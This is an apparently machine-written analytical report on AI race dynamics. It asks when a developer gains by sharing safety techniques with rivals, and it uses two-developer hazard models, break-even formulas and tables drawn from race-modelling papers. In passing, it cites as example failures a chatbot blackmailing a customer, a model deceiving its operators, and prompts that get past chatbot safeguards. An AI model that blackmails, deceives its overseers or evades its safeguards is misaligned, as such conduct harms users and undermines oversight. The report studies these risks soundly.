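# Sharing Safety Techniques with Competitors in a Race That Could End in Catastrophe for All

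## What kind of race is this, and what is a safety technique?

A technology race is a competition in which several developers work toward the same breakthrough and whoever gets there first takes most of the reward. Some of these races have a common downside, meaning a catastrophe that would harm every competitor, whoever caused it. Biological weapons come close to this. *Information Hazards in AI Races* notes that they are relatively likely to infect the user, which some people give as the reason states have seldom used them. Most of the recent literature is about artificial intelligence (AI). Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google compete to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that perform a wide range of cognitive tasks at or above the human level. Many researchers, and some heads of those same companies, think that a badly controlled AGI could end in catastrophe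 for everyone.

In an ordinary patent race, a firm that cuts corners mostly risks its own money. When an accident could harm everyone, a developer that speeds up gets the full benefit of its better odds of winning, while part of the added danger falls on its rivals. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, calls this the hazard externality. The shared danger also gives every developer a selfish interest in its rivals' safety. A developer that finds a way to make the technology less dangerous can keep the method to itself and stay exposed to accidents at rivals that lack it, or it can share the method and perhaps help a rival win or tempt it to go faster.

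In this report, speed means how hard a developer pushes to increase capability. More speed improves the developer's chance of winning but also increases the danger. A precaution is what a developer gives up in speed or performance to lower the chance of catastrophe, such as the months spent on extra testing before a release.

### Where models of such races come from

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives a small model that later papers still build on. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and some maximum μ, and picks a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability equal to the winner's safety level s, in which case the winner gets 1 and every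 other team gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. Otherwise there is a disaster and every team gets 0. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) gives the example that at e = 0.4, a team regards a rival's victory as 40% as bad as the disaster.

Suppose no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety level s by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s·e to it, where e is enmity. But the team also runs ε more risk of disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway, which have probability 1/n with n teams. The gain and loss balance at s = μ/(e·n), or at full safety if that number exceeds 1. With two teams, maximal enmity and μ = 1, each team settles on s = 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams it is 80%. With two teams and enmity cut to 0.5, it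 is zero.

Armstrong and colleagues also found, to their surprise, that information makes things worse. Once the two teams in this example learn their own capabilities, or everyone's, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67%. This information is about the teams' positions in the race, not about how to build the technology safely. The researchers write favourably but briefly about sharing itself, listing "sharing technologies or discoveries" among the ways to build trust and so reduce enmity.

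The most direct successor, *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When a fixed pool of resources is spread over more firms, more of it goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and the risk of doom rises. Once the number of firms passes a critical number, the expected value of reaching AGI for a firm turns from positive to negative, but the firms still race. Dziuda explained in an account from the University of Chicago's public policy school, UChicago Harris (2026), that a catastrophe hits a firm whether or not it takes part, so the firm may as well take part and hope to win. Giving each firm more resources always hastens AGI, but whether it raises or lowers the risk of doom depends on whether the number of firms is above or below the critical number.

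These conclusions are deduced from assumptions, and no one has tested them against a real race of this kind. They agree that rivalry moves effort from safety to speed largely because they rest on the same assumption, that safety and speed draw on the same effort. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, gaining a unit of safety always means losing a unit of score. The model therefore leaves out discoveries that would let developers gain safety while giving up less score, and such discoveries are what developers could share.

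### Techniques, warnings and capability findings

A safety technique is a method that lowers the chance of an accident and that any developer could use once it knows how. Examples include a training procedure that makes a model less likely to deceive its operators and a tool for reading a model's internal workings (interpretability). Precautions slow a developer down, and a good technique is knowledge that lets it reach the same level of safety while giving up less speed. A large safety staff or a careful chief executive may lower the danger just as much, but neither is a technique, because a rival cannot acquire either by reading a paper.

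A warning is narrower than a method. It tells a rival about a particular flaw or threat, such as a kind of prompt that gets past chatbots' safeguards or a hacking group that is trying to steal model files. The rival still has to find or apply a remedy, and the warning loses its value once everyone has done so. The sender may also reveal a weakness of its own, so warnings raise different commercial and legal questions than methods do.

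A capability finding is knowledge that makes systems more powerful or quicker to build, such as a better way of using computing power in training. Gan insists that publishing capability findings affects a race differently from publishing safety findings. The two can overlap, and *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* treats this as a central difficulty. Some safety measures also advance capabilities, and some can't be carried out without advanced capabilities (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues). A safety technique that also makes systems more capable or quicker to build is a dual-use technique.

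### Knowledge as a public good

Economists sort goods by two properties. A good is rival if one person's use leaves less for others, and excludable if its holder can keep others out. Blomquist and colleagues give international examples. An oil reserve is rival and excludable, which makes it a private good. Ocean fish stocks are rival but not excludable, so they are a common good. A satellite network is excludable but not rival, so it is a club good. A stable climate is neither rival nor excludable, so it is a public good.

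A safety technique is non-rival, since ten developers can train their models with the same method without leaving less of it for anyone. It is excludable as long as its discoverer keeps it secret. If a few companies share it under an agreement, it is a club good. It becomes a public good only on release, which is hard to undo. Blomquist and colleagues expect secrecy to be temporary, because this sort of knowledge tends eventually to influence practice across a field in which free preprints and open-source code have been the norm. That expectation rests on past habits, which developers can change. In the meantime, some knowledge leaks through published papers, products that others can study, and staff who change employers. Spillover is the part of one developer's research that reaches its rivals, by whatever route.

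A safety technique can protect developers who don't know it. If a developer uses a secret method that makes it less likely to cause a catastrophe, its rivals are safer too, and nobody can exclude them from that benefit. This is one reason to expect developers to underinvest in safety research and to free ride, doing less of it because they can rely on others' results.

### The two-developer model

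A model with two developers is enough to put these pieces together. It is an illustration only: nobody has measured its quantities.

Developer 1 moves at speed x1 and developer 2 at speed x2. Each unit of speed adds some danger, c1 for developer 1 and c2 for developer 2. The total danger is the hazard, H = c1·x1 + c2·x2, and the chance that no catastrophe happens is

S = exp(−(c1·x1 + c2·x2)).

Hazards add up across developers and, unlike probabilities, can exceed 1. A total hazard of H gives a probability of catastrophe of 1 − exp(−H). Gan makes the same conversion, and his most dangerous scenario, a 75% chance of catastrophe, corresponds to a hazard of about 1.39.

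The prize is worth 1. Developer 1 wins it with probability p = x1/(x1 + x2), so a developer that is twice as fast as its rival wins two times out of three. If developer 1 loses and no catastrophe happens, it still gets a share b of the prize. This share is its stake in the rival's win. It might come from a market large enough for two, or from living in a world that the rival's technology has made richer. It plays the part of 1 − e in Armstrong and colleagues' model, so high enmity means a low b. Multiplying by the chance of survival gives developer 1's expected payoff:

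S·(b + (1 − b)·p).

Developer 2's payoff has 1 − p in place of p.

In the starting case both speeds are 0.4, both c1 and c2 are 1, and b is 0, so the loser gets nothing. Each developer contributes a hazard of 0.4, which alone would mean a 33% chance of catastrophe. The total hazard is 0.8, so S = exp(−0.8) ≈ 0.449, and the chance of catastrophe is about 55%. This is less than the sum of the two 33% chances because the catastrophe can happen only once. If there is no catastrophe, each developer wins half the time, so each has a payoff of 0.449 × 0.5, about 0.225.

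Two changes of speed show why this is a race.

| Speeds (developer 1, developer 2) | Total hazard | Chance of catastrophe | Payoff to developer 1 | Payoff to developer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4, 0.4 | 0.8 | 55% | 0.225 | 0.225 |
| 0.5, 0.4 | 0.9 | 59% | 0.226 | 0.181 |
| 0.2, 0.2 | 0.4 | 33% | 0.335 | 0.335 |

If developer 1 alone speeds up to 0.5, it gains about 0.001 and developer 2 loses 0.044. If both slow down to 0.2, both are much better off, but neither can bring that about alone. The incentive to speed up depends heavily on the stake b. With b = 0.5, developer 1's payoff in the starting case is 0.337, and speeding up to 0.5 would lower it to 0.316 because the better odds of winning no longer make up for the added danger.

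A developer's own hazard therefore restrains it, at least somewhat. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a bleaker conclusion. In that paper the catastrophe enters every player's payoff, the risk terms cancel when a player decides when to deploy, and the size of the catastrophe does not deter anyone. Half of this cancellation also appears in the two-developer model. Developer 2's hazard multiplies developer 1's payoff by exp(−c2·x2) whatever speed developer 1 picks, so it does not affect that choice. Developer 1's own hazard does affect the choice, because it grows with developer 1's speed. Which model is closer to the truth depends on whether a developer believes that slowing down on its own would make a catastrophe less likely, or that the danger is much the same whoever gets there first.

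Sharing changes different parameters of the model depending on what is shared. A safety technique lowers the recipient's c. A warning also lowers c, but only temporarily and only for one flaw. A capability finding raises the recipient's speed limit, which is the highest speed it can reach with its compute, staff and knowledge (some papers call this the performance boundary). A dual-use technique both lowers c and raises the speed limit.

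The two-developer model leaves out some considerations that affect whether sharing is worthwhile, including other possibilities for who creates the danger. It adds up both developers' hazards, so a slow and careless rival is dangerous even if it never wins. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, only the winner's safety counts. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) tie the danger to how far the capability of the leader, the developer that is ahead, exceeds a safety threshold that rises at a fixed rate. In either case, the leader benefits less from the laggard, the developer that is behind, having a technique than it does when hazards add up.

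The two-developer model also leaves out time, since each developer picks one speed and keeps it. Fudenberg and Koh describe the models of Armstrong and colleagues and of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues as static in the same way. In Fudenberg and Koh's own model, two firms can change speed at any moment and see what the other has done, so each can make its restraint depend on the other's. The two-developer model also has no penalty for delay. If both developers slowed almost to a halt, the chance of catastrophe would approach zero and each payoff would approach 0.5, because the prize is worth the same however late it arrives. Gan's labs discount the future by 0.25% a month, so they have a reason to hurry even without a rival. In his model and in Fudenberg and Koh's, a pause does not end the danger, because existing systems stay risky.

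The values of c1 and c2 stay fixed until somebody changes them, whereas in Gan's model safety knowledge builds up month by month. A year of safety research at his baseline level multiplies the hazard at every later stage by about 0.36. This figure also comes from an illustrative scenario, but it suggests how much could depend on who holds the knowledge.

Finally, the payoffs include only what the two developers stand to win or lose, not the harm to everyone else who would die or suffer in the catastrophe. An arrangement that suits both developers can therefore still carry more risk than the public would accept.

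## When does a developer gain by giving a safety technique to a rival?

Suppose developer 1 finds a safety technique that halves its hazard per unit of speed, so its c falls from 1 to 0.5. Both developers keep moving at 0.4, and b is still 0, so the loser of the race gets nothing. If developer 1 keeps the technique to itself, its hazard falls to 0.2 and developer 2's stays at 0.4, for a total of 0.6. The chance of catastrophe falls from 55% to 45%, and developer 1's payoff rises from 0.225 to 0.274. Developer 2's payoff rises by the same amount, even without the technique. If developer 1 shares the technique, the total hazard falls to 0.4, the chance of catastrophe falls to 33%, and both payoffs rise to 0.335.

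Developer 1 therefore gains about 22% by giving the technique away, even if it gets nothing in return, because developer 2 is now less likely to have an accident that would deprive developer 1 of the prize. This comparison assumes that neither developer speeds up once it is safer, which is doubtful, and that the gift doesn't change the odds of the race, which it often does. A rival that can make its system safe with less testing may release it sooner, and customers who preferred the other product because it was safer lose that reason.

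### The largest loss worth accepting

Let d be the hazard that the gift removes, here 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, and let l be the chance of winning that developer 1 loses by making it. Sharing multiplies the chance of survival by exp(d) and lowers the chance of winning from p to p − l. Developer 1's payoff is then

S·exp(d)·(b + (1 − b)·(p − l)),

compared with S·(b + (1 − b)·p) if it keeps the technique. The survival factor S appears in both expressions and cancels. Setting them equal and solving for l gives the largest loss that developer 1 should accept:

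l = (1 − exp(−d))·(p + b/(1 − b)).

When two developers are level in the race (p = 0.5), the condition gives these limits, in percentage points of the chance of winning.

| Hazard removed (d) | b = 0 | b = 0.25 | b = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.5 |
| 0.05 | 2.4 | 4.1 | 7.3 |
| 0.2 | 9 | 15 | 27 |

If developer 1 keeps the technique, it loses a fraction 1 − exp(−d) of the payoff it would get by sharing, about 18% when d is 0.2. In a real decision, d is the rival's speed times the reduction in its danger per unit of speed, so sharing does more good when the rival is fast and careless. Because S cancels, developer 1 only needs to estimate how much safer the rival would become, without knowing how dangerous the race is overall.

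The term p appears because survival is worth more to a developer that expects to win. With b = 0 and d = 0.2, a leader with an 80% chance of winning still gains from sharing if its chance falls by less than 14.5 percentage points. For a laggard with a 20% chance, the limit is 3.6 points. Both limits are 18% of the developer's initial chance.

The term b/(1 − b) is the ratio of what a developer gets by losing to what winning would add. When b is 0.5, a developer that loses still gets half the value of winning, so it has much less reason to protect its chance of winning. A trailing developer with a 20% chance of winning and b = 0.5 should share the technique with d = 0.2 even if sharing made it certain to lose. Armstrong and colleagues mention, but leave aside, teams that hate each other enough to prefer a disaster to a rival's victory. For such a team b is negative, and if it is likely enough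 to lose, it would refuse to share even if sharing didn't reduce its chance of winning. At b = −0.5, it would refuse if that chance were below one third.

Gan's scenario gives a rough conversion from these points to time. His labs compete for a prize three times as large as the value each keeps win or lose, which makes b 0.25. Each month of head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by about 1.08. At that rate, the 9-point loss in the table corresponds to the rival gaining about five months, the 15-point loss to a little over eight months, and the half-point loss to about eight days. Gan chose 1.08 so that his racing labs would put half of their compute into capability research, and did not estimate it from data, so these conversions are only as reliable as that assumption.

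How dangerous a lab thinks its rivals are matters even more. In Gan's worst scenario, with a 75% chance of catastrophe, each of three labs contributes a hazard of about 0.46. A technique that halved the hazard of both rivals would remove 0.46 in total, and a lab with a one-in-three chance of winning should be willing to give up as many as 25 of those 33 percentage points to share it. In his milder scenario, with a 25% chance of catastrophe, the limit is 6 points. For a lab that puts the total chance of catastrophe at 1%, it is about 0.2. Two labs that accept this reasoning can therefore decide differently if they disagree about how large the danger is.

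### If only the winner's system can cause the catastrophe

The break-even condition counts the rival's hazard whether or not the rival wins, whereas Armstrong and colleagues count only the winner's. Write s1 and s2 for the chance that each developer's system works safely if that developer wins. Developer 1's payoff becomes

p·s1 + (1 − p)·b·s2.

The rival's safety, s2, now appears only in a term that includes b, so it drops out when b = 0. Developer 1 then gets nothing whether developer 2 wins safely or wins and destroys everything, so it has no selfish reason to prefer one outcome to the other. It never gains by sharing, and nothing makes up for any drop in its odds of winning. Bova and colleagues write a team's expected payoff in the same form. The team gets the full benefit of safety in the 1/n of cases where it wins and a fraction 1 − e of that benefit in the rest, and this fraction is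 zero at maximal enmity (e = 1).

Sharing can pay again when b is above 0, but by less. If the technique leaves both systems equally safe, the largest loss worth accepting is

(1 − exp(−d))·(1 − p)·b/(1 − b).

This comes to 9 points with d = 0.2, p = 0.5 and b = 0.5, compared with 27 when hazards add up. The effect of p also reverses because the gift now matters only if the rival wins, so a laggard has more reason to share with the leader than the leader has to share with the laggard. At b = 0.5, a laggard with a 20% chance of winning should accept a loss of up to 14.5 points, while a leader with an 80% chance should accept only 3.6.

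Which version is closer to the truth depends largely on what the losing lab does once another lab has won. Gan counts each lab's hazard over its whole 18-month path, even if the lab finishes late, and puts three quarters of that hazard in the last 3 months. If a lab six months behind on the same path stops when the leader finishes, it will have produced less than a quarter of its hazard, and the leader would gain little by making it safer. If it carries on, all of its hazard counts.

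Fudenberg and Koh study an intermediate case in which the laggard always races, while the leader races to a chosen distance above the safety threshold and then pauses until safety or its rival catches up. The laggard can therefore catch up, and once its system is also at the frontier, the leader would have some reason to care how safe that system is.

At the far extreme, each company is harmed only by its own accidents. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes a game of this kind for testing how language models behave in an AI race. Two companies choose between safe and unsafe development in each round, and the unsafe option moves a company forward 1.5 times as fast. Unsafe choices add to the risk that the company loses everything it has earned, including the prize, at the end of the game. The other company keeps its earnings if this happens, so neither company has a selfish reason to make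 its rival safer, whatever b is.

### What models of scientific sharing add

Scientists face a similar choice when they compete for a discovery, because the credit goes to whoever makes it first. In *Scientific Sharing, Communism, and the Social Contract*, Strevens (2017) uses mathematical models of discovery to argue that rival research programmes would all be willing to sign a contract to share what they know. He considers a race that two programmes would both finish given enough time, and calls each programme's chance of finishing first its race-clinching probability.

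Sharing leaves each programme's chance of winning unchanged if it brings both forward by the same amount of time or shortens both timetables by the same factor. Suppose one programme would need 10 months and the other 12. If sharing takes two months off both, or halves both, the same programme still wins. If it halves only the slower programme's time, that programme wins instead, and the other would have done better not to share. The result therefore supports only sharing that leaves the odds unchanged.

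Sharing does a developer no harm if it leaves the odds of winning unchanged. It becomes attractive because, without sharing, perhaps nobody will make the discovery. Suppose each programme has a 50% chance of succeeding, and each is equally likely to be first if both succeed. Each then wins 37.5% of the time, and nobody wins 25% of the time. If sharing raises both chances of success to 60%, each wins 42% of the time and nobody wins only 16% of the time. But the gains have to be reasonably even. If sharing raised one programme's chance of success to 55% and its rival's to 90%, the first would win only about 30% of the time, even though its chance of being first if both succeeded had not changed.

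Even when the contract suits everyone, each programme does better by breaking it. *Communism and the Incentive to Share in Science* (Heesen 2017) describes Strevens's result as a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which everybody gains if all cooperate but each individual gains by not cooperating, which is why Strevens's scientists need a contract. ("Communism" is the sociologist Robert Merton's name for the norm that scientific findings belong to the community.)

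Safety techniques fit Strevens's condition more easily than most research. A technique that speeds nobody up can't change the order in which developers finish, and a catastrophe is like a discovery that nobody makes, because nobody collects the prize in either case. But a developer that gives away a safety technique is safer as soon as the rival uses it, whereas a scientist who gives away data gains nothing until others reciprocate. The developer therefore has reason to share without a contract if its loss is below the break-even level.

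When sharing lowers the giver's chance of winning by more than the break-even amount, the developers are back in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose each developer holds a technique that the other lacks, and the total hazard is 0.8 while both keep them secret. Each gift reduces the hazard by 0.2 but lowers the giver's chance of winning by 12 percentage points, above the break-even loss of 9. If neither shares, each has a payoff of 0.225. If only developer 1 shares, its payoff drops to 0.209 and developer 2's rises to 0.340. If both share, their chances of winning are unchanged and each gets 0.335. Each developer does slightly better by keeping its technique secret whatever the other does, even though both would do much better if they swapped.

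Heesen thinks that scientists often need no contract, because they can claim credit for intermediate results. In his model, everyone shares if the credit for each stage of a project is proportional to its difficulty, or if earlier stages earn relatively more. Sharing breaks down when later stages earn more credit relative to their difficulty. In one example, a project has two equally rewarded stages, and the second takes a third as long as the first. If one scientist publishes and the other withholds, the one who withholds expects 17 of the 32 units of credit instead of 16, so both end up withholding. Heesen also cites the physicists Schawlow and Townes, who published the theory behind the laser. Another team then built the first working laser, apparently in part because the publication had encouraged Schawlow and Townes's competitors.

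In a race for AGI, most of the reward probably comes at the end. Heesen's argument therefore gives little reason to expect rivals to publish their capability findings unprompted. It could still apply to safety techniques if developers earned enough reputation or money by publishing them.

### Does one company's safety failure discredit the whole industry?

Some writers on AI safety give a reason to share that doesn't depend on the risk of catastrophe. If a company's chatbot can't do a task, the customer can try a competitor's and see the difference at once. If the chatbot blackmails the customer, competitors can't easily show that theirs wouldn't, because such failures are rare, and the customer may give up on AI altogether. On this view, a capability failure hurts only the company whose product failed, while a safety failure hurts every company, so companies should share safety research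 and keep capability research to themselves.

The same writers add that a customer can recover from a capability failure but not from extinction. That is true, but d, the common downside, already includes extinction. Backlash matters separately only for accidents that fall short of catastrophe.

As a rough calculation, suppose a bad accident at developer 2 would cost the whole industry a tenth of its value, and the technique would lower the chance of such an accident from 50% to 30%. The expected value of the prize then rises by about 2%. With p = 0.5 and b = 0, developer 1 should be willing to give up about one point of its chance of winning in exchange. This is much less than the 9 points in the main example, but a developer who thinks talk of catastrophe is absurd can still accept this reason for sharing.

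*To regulate or not* (2019) models a race on the opposite assumption. Teams share a market in proportion to their speed, and unsafe teams are faster. With some probability, the unsafe teams are exposed and earn nothing, and the safe teams divide the market among themselves. Suppose there are two teams, one safe and one unsafe, and the unsafe team is 1.5 times as fast. The safe team gets 40% of the market if its rival is not exposed and all of it if the rival is. If both were safe, each would get half. When the chance of exposure is above one in six, the safe team earns more on average with an unsafe rival than with a safe one, so giving that rival a safety technique would be a mistake.

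The two assumptions differ about where customers go after an accident, and whether the other developer gains or loses customers depends partly on who had the accident. Suppose developer 1 has 80% of the market and developer 2 has 20%. If an accident at developer 2 drives away 15% of developer 1's customers and half of developer 2's customers switch to developer 1, developer 1 loses 12 points of the market and gains 10. If the accident happens at developer 1 and customers react the same way, developer 2 loses 3 points and gains 40. Backlash can therefore give a leader a reason to make the laggard safer, while the laggard would gain from the leader's accident.

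The backlash argument also fails if customers can tell which product is safer, and for some safety work they can. They notice in everyday use when a model refuses dangerous requests without also refusing harmless ones, and they reward this much as they would reward a capability. They are far less likely to notice whether a model would deceive its operators in rare conditions, so the argument is strongest for techniques against rare failures. Neither the backlash argument nor *To regulate or not* is based on data about what customers do after an accident, so backlash is at best a modest extra reason to share.

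### Rivals that ignore the technique, have it already or hide what they do

The developer gets these gains only if sharing the technique changes what the rival does. If the chance of that is a, exp(−d) in the break-even condition becomes 1/(1 − a + a·exp(d)). With d = 0.2, p = 0.5 and b = 0, the largest loss worth accepting is 9 points when a is 100%, 5 points when a is 50% and 2.6 points when a is 25%.

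The same arithmetic applies to the rival's decision whether to adopt the technique. Adopting it removes d from a hazard that the rival also faces, so the rival should adopt it if doing so reduces its chance of winning by less than its own break-even loss. When two developers are level and b is 0, the rival will give up as much as 9 points of its chance of winning to use a technique that removes 0.2, but only half a point for one that removes 0.01. It will probably not use a demanding technique with a small effect. If the rival thinks the hazard is a tenth of what the giver believes, it will value the technique about a tenth as much, so a rival that takes the danger lightly may be the least likely to accept help with it.

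A rival that ignores a safety technique usually gains no advantage from it, so the developer that shared it loses little. If the technique adds a time-consuming step to training, a rival that adopts it slows down, and the giver ends up both safer and more likely to win, whereas a technique that replaces months of expensive testing speeds the rival up. Sharing is bad for the giver when the rival takes only the part of a technique that raises capability.

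If the rival already has the technique, d is zero. More often the rival would have found it later, and the gift reduces the rival's hazard only until then. In Gan's worst scenario, a lab's hazard totals 0.46. If a rival on that path received a technique at the start that halved its hazard, the gift would remove 0.23 if the rival would never have found the technique, but only about 0.06 if it would have found it after 15 months, because most of the danger comes later. A gift in month 15 that saved the rival three months of searching would remove about 0.17.

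Outsiders often can't see whether a rival uses a technique, because developers apply many techniques during training. With speeds fixed, a technique the rival uses lowers the hazard whether or not the giver can see that it is in use. But the giver has to guess a in advance, can't learn from one gift whether the next is worth making, and can't make further gifts depend on the use of earlier ones. The rival can also claim to use a technique that it has dropped because it was slow or expensive. Techniques whose effects show in a released product are easier to check. For example, a company that shares a defence against a trick for getting past a chatbot's safeguards can test that trick on the rival's chatbot.

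## Do rivals turn a shared safety technique into more speed?

The break-even figures all assume that neither developer changes speed after one of them gives a technique away. But a developer whose system has become less dangerous may decide to go faster. Taking more risk because an activity has become safer is called risk compensation. The best-known example comes from the economist Sam Peltzman, who argued in 1975 that drivers largely offset the benefits of safer cars by driving more dangerously.

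A shared safety technique lowers the chance of catastrophe at any given speed, but it also encourages rivals to move faster, which raises it. The increase can be smaller than the reduction, equal to it or larger, as *notes on risk compensation*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, explains.

### What happens when developers choose their speeds

Suppose that both developers in the two-developer model choose their speeds freely and that b is 0, so the loser gets nothing. Developer 1's payoff is then

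exp(−(c1·x1 + c2·x2))·x1/(x1 + x2).

If developer 1 speeds up slightly, its chance of survival falls at a proportional rate of c1 per unit of speed. Its chance of winning, p, rises at a proportional rate of 1/x1 − 1/(x1 + x2), which equals (1 − p)/x1. Developer 1 speeds up until the two rates are equal, so

c1·x1 = 1 − p.

In other words, developer 1 adds as much hazard as its chance of losing. Developer 2 reasons in the same way, which gives c2·x2 = p. Adding the two conditions gives

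c1·x1 + c2·x2 = 1.

The total hazard is 1 for any c1 and c2, so the chance of catastrophe is always 63%. If both developers have the same c, each wins half the time and moves at speed x = 1/(2c). With c = 1, both move at 0.5 and each has a payoff of 0.184. If a technique halves c for both, they move at 1 and the technology arrives sooner, but the risk and the payoffs stay the same.

Now suppose that only developer 1 has the technique, so c1 is 0.5 and c2 is 1. Dividing one condition by the other shows that developer 1 moves √2 times as fast as developer 2. The speeds are 0.83 and 0.59, and developer 1 wins 59% of the time. Its payoff is 0.216, compared with 0.184 if it shares, so it keeps the technique to itself. The total hazard is 1 in both cases, so sharing would make nobody safer and would only shift about 9 percentage points of the chance of winning from developer 1 to developer 2. In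 the break-even condition, the hazard removed (d) is zero, so no loss is worth accepting.

Developer 2 also speeds up, from 0.5 to 0.59, when developer 1 keeps the technique to itself, even though its own system is no safer. Developer 2 is now more likely to lose the race, so it has less to protect by being careful.

A stake in the rival's win makes the race safer, but a technique that both developers use still doesn't change the chance of catastrophe. With equal c, the total hazard becomes (1 − b)/(1 + b). When b is 0.5, that is one third, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 28%. Developer 1 still does better by withholding the technique, with a payoff of 0.595 instead of 0.537. A shared technique would also leave the hazard unchanged if danger grew with the square of speed instead of in proportion to it. The total hazard with b = 0 would then be 0.5 instead of 1, whatever c is. This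 result assumes that the chance of winning depends only on the ratio of the two speeds and that nothing except danger holds the developers back.

Developers choose their speeds according to how safe they believe a technique is, but the hazard depends on how safe it really is. Suppose both developers think a technique has cut c from 1 to 0.5, when it has only cut it to 0.8. Each then moves at speed 1, the total hazard is 1.6, and the chance of catastrophe rises from 63% to 80%. If they instead believe c is 0.8 when it is really 0.5, the chance falls to 46%. The giver should therefore be as careful to share evidence of a technique's limits as to share the technique itself.

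### Why a speed limit makes sharing worthwhile again

In practice, each developer has a maximum speed. If it is 0.4 for both, then with c = 1 both would like to move at 0.5 but are already held to 0.4. After a technique halves c, they would like to move at 1 but still can't exceed 0.4. Only the direct effect remains, so the payoffs are the same as with fixed speeds and developer 1 gains by sharing.

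Between these extremes, the benefit of sharing shrinks as the limit rises.

| Speed limit | Chance of catastrophe if developer 1 withholds | Chance of catastrophe if it shares | Payoff to developer 1 if it withholds | Payoff to developer 1 if it shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 45% | 33% | 0.274 | 0.335 |
| 0.6 | 56% | 45% | 0.231 | 0.274 |
| 0.8 | 62% | 55% | 0.218 | 0.225 |
| None | 63% | 63% | 0.216 | 0.184 |

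Developer 1 stops gaining from sharing the technique when the speed limit is above about 0.84. That is about two thirds faster than the speed of 0.5 that both developers would have moved at without the technique, so the rival must be able to speed up considerably before it cancels the benefit of sharing.

Robert Trager, Paolo Bova, Nicholas Emery-Xu, Eoghan Stafford and Allan Dafoe studied the same question in a 2022 working paper, using their safety-performance tradeoff model. Modeling Cooperation, a group that worked with Trager to turn the model into a web app, introduced it by asking how a hypothetical case could come about. In this case, researchers find a cheap way to make many AI systems follow human values and tell every company and government about it, but the systems that companies deploy some years later are as risky as before.

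In the model, each level of safety limits the performance a company can reach. A company that accepts more risk gets a more capable system if it avoids disaster. A safety breakthrough makes a system of given performance safer, but it also makes the risk of a more powerful system acceptable, and a company that fears losing to its rivals will build one. Modeling Cooperation writes that this competition can erode the breakthrough's entire benefit.

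The exception is a company at its performance boundary, or speed limit. It has no practical way to turn safety into performance, so every safety improvement lowers risk. If companies start below the boundary, small improvements may not lower risk until the cost of safety has fallen far enough for them to reach it. The same happens in the two-developer model. With a speed limit of 0.8, a shared technique that cuts c by less than 37.5% leaves the total hazard at 1. Cutting c by half lowers the hazard to 0.8, and cutting c by three quarters lowers the hazard to 0.4.

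Modeling Cooperation therefore suggests that safety improvements may do the most good at companies that care little about safety. These are probably at their boundary already, whereas a careful company has been holding back and could respond by becoming less careful. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) similarly finds that, in its model, it is often better to subsidise the less safety-conscious developer, because its safety-conscious rival won't give up as much safety to keep pace. This result applies only to developers that value safety because it protects the returns from performance. A developer that cared about safety for its own sake would respond differently.

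A careless company may not adopt the technique at all, so the best recipient is probably one that is willing to use it but already moving about as fast as it can.

### Can a safety gain make things worse?

In the safety-performance tradeoff model, a safety improvement can even raise total risk. According to Modeling Cooperation, this happens only if the improvement works at every level of performance and a particular mathematical formula determines the winner. The group calls both assumptions "quite restrictive" and thinks the result is highly unlikely to apply in practice.

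The first assumption matters because a technique that worked only on modest systems would give no one a reason to build a powerful one. The two-developer model shows how the second could matter. Suppose that winning depends on the difference between the two speeds instead of their ratio, and that each extra 0.1 of speed multiplies a developer's odds by about 1.2. When the developers are level, extra speed raises the chance of winning at a proportional rate of 0.9 per unit. With c = 1, it reduces survival at a proportional rate of 1 per unit, so both developers stay at zero speed. If a shared technique halves c, speed becomes worthwhile and both go as fast as they can. If the maximum speed is 0.4, the chance of catastrophe rises from zero to 33%. Halving c again reduces it to 18%.

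A developer without a rival can behave like this too. *notes on risk compensation* models a single lab that chooses a capability level C after others have done an amount S of safety work. The chance of survival is exp(−C/S), and the lab's expected utility is exp(−C/S)·(C + k), where k is how much better life without AI is than the catastrophe. The lab does best at C = S − k. If k is 0, the chance of survival is 1/e, about 37%, whatever S is. If k is 1 and S is 1, the lab builds nothing and survival is certain. With k still 1, raising S to 2 lowers the chance of survival to 61%, and raising it to 4 lowers it to 47%.

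But these results assume that more capability always brings more utility. If nothing beyond C = 3 is worth building, raising S from 4 to 8 raises the chance of survival to 69%. The essay compares this with aviation. If aeroplanes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' first prototypes, almost nobody would fly and there would be fewer crashes. Once planes were safe enough for wide use, though, further safety work greatly reduced the risk of each flight, because passengers gained little from flying more recklessly.

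### How enmity between rivals changes the result

*Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary draft by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), shows how two rival states can switch abruptly from caution to recklessness. Each state has one of three levels of knowledge about a dangerous technology and may move up a level in each period. It can wait, deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, or deploy a weaker version it understands better. A state at the top level can win without risk, which gives a state below that level a reason to wait. Each state's payoff is −1 if there is a disaster, −e if it loses the race, where e is the enmity between the two, and 0 if it wins. Since e is below 1, both would rather lose the race than have a disaster.

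In Stafford and colleagues' charts, the leader starts at the second level and the laggard at the first. The weaker version carries a 5% risk of disaster each time a state deploys it, and they vary the risk of the most powerful version. The table shows the chance that the race ends in disaster, calculated from their parameters. Where the model has several equilibria, they use the least dangerous one.

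| Risk each time a state deploys its most powerful version | Chance of disaster, enmity 0.3 | Chance of disaster, enmity 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 22% | 4% | 24% |
| 18% | 9% | 19% |
| 16% | 17% | 17% |
| 10% | 11% | 11% |

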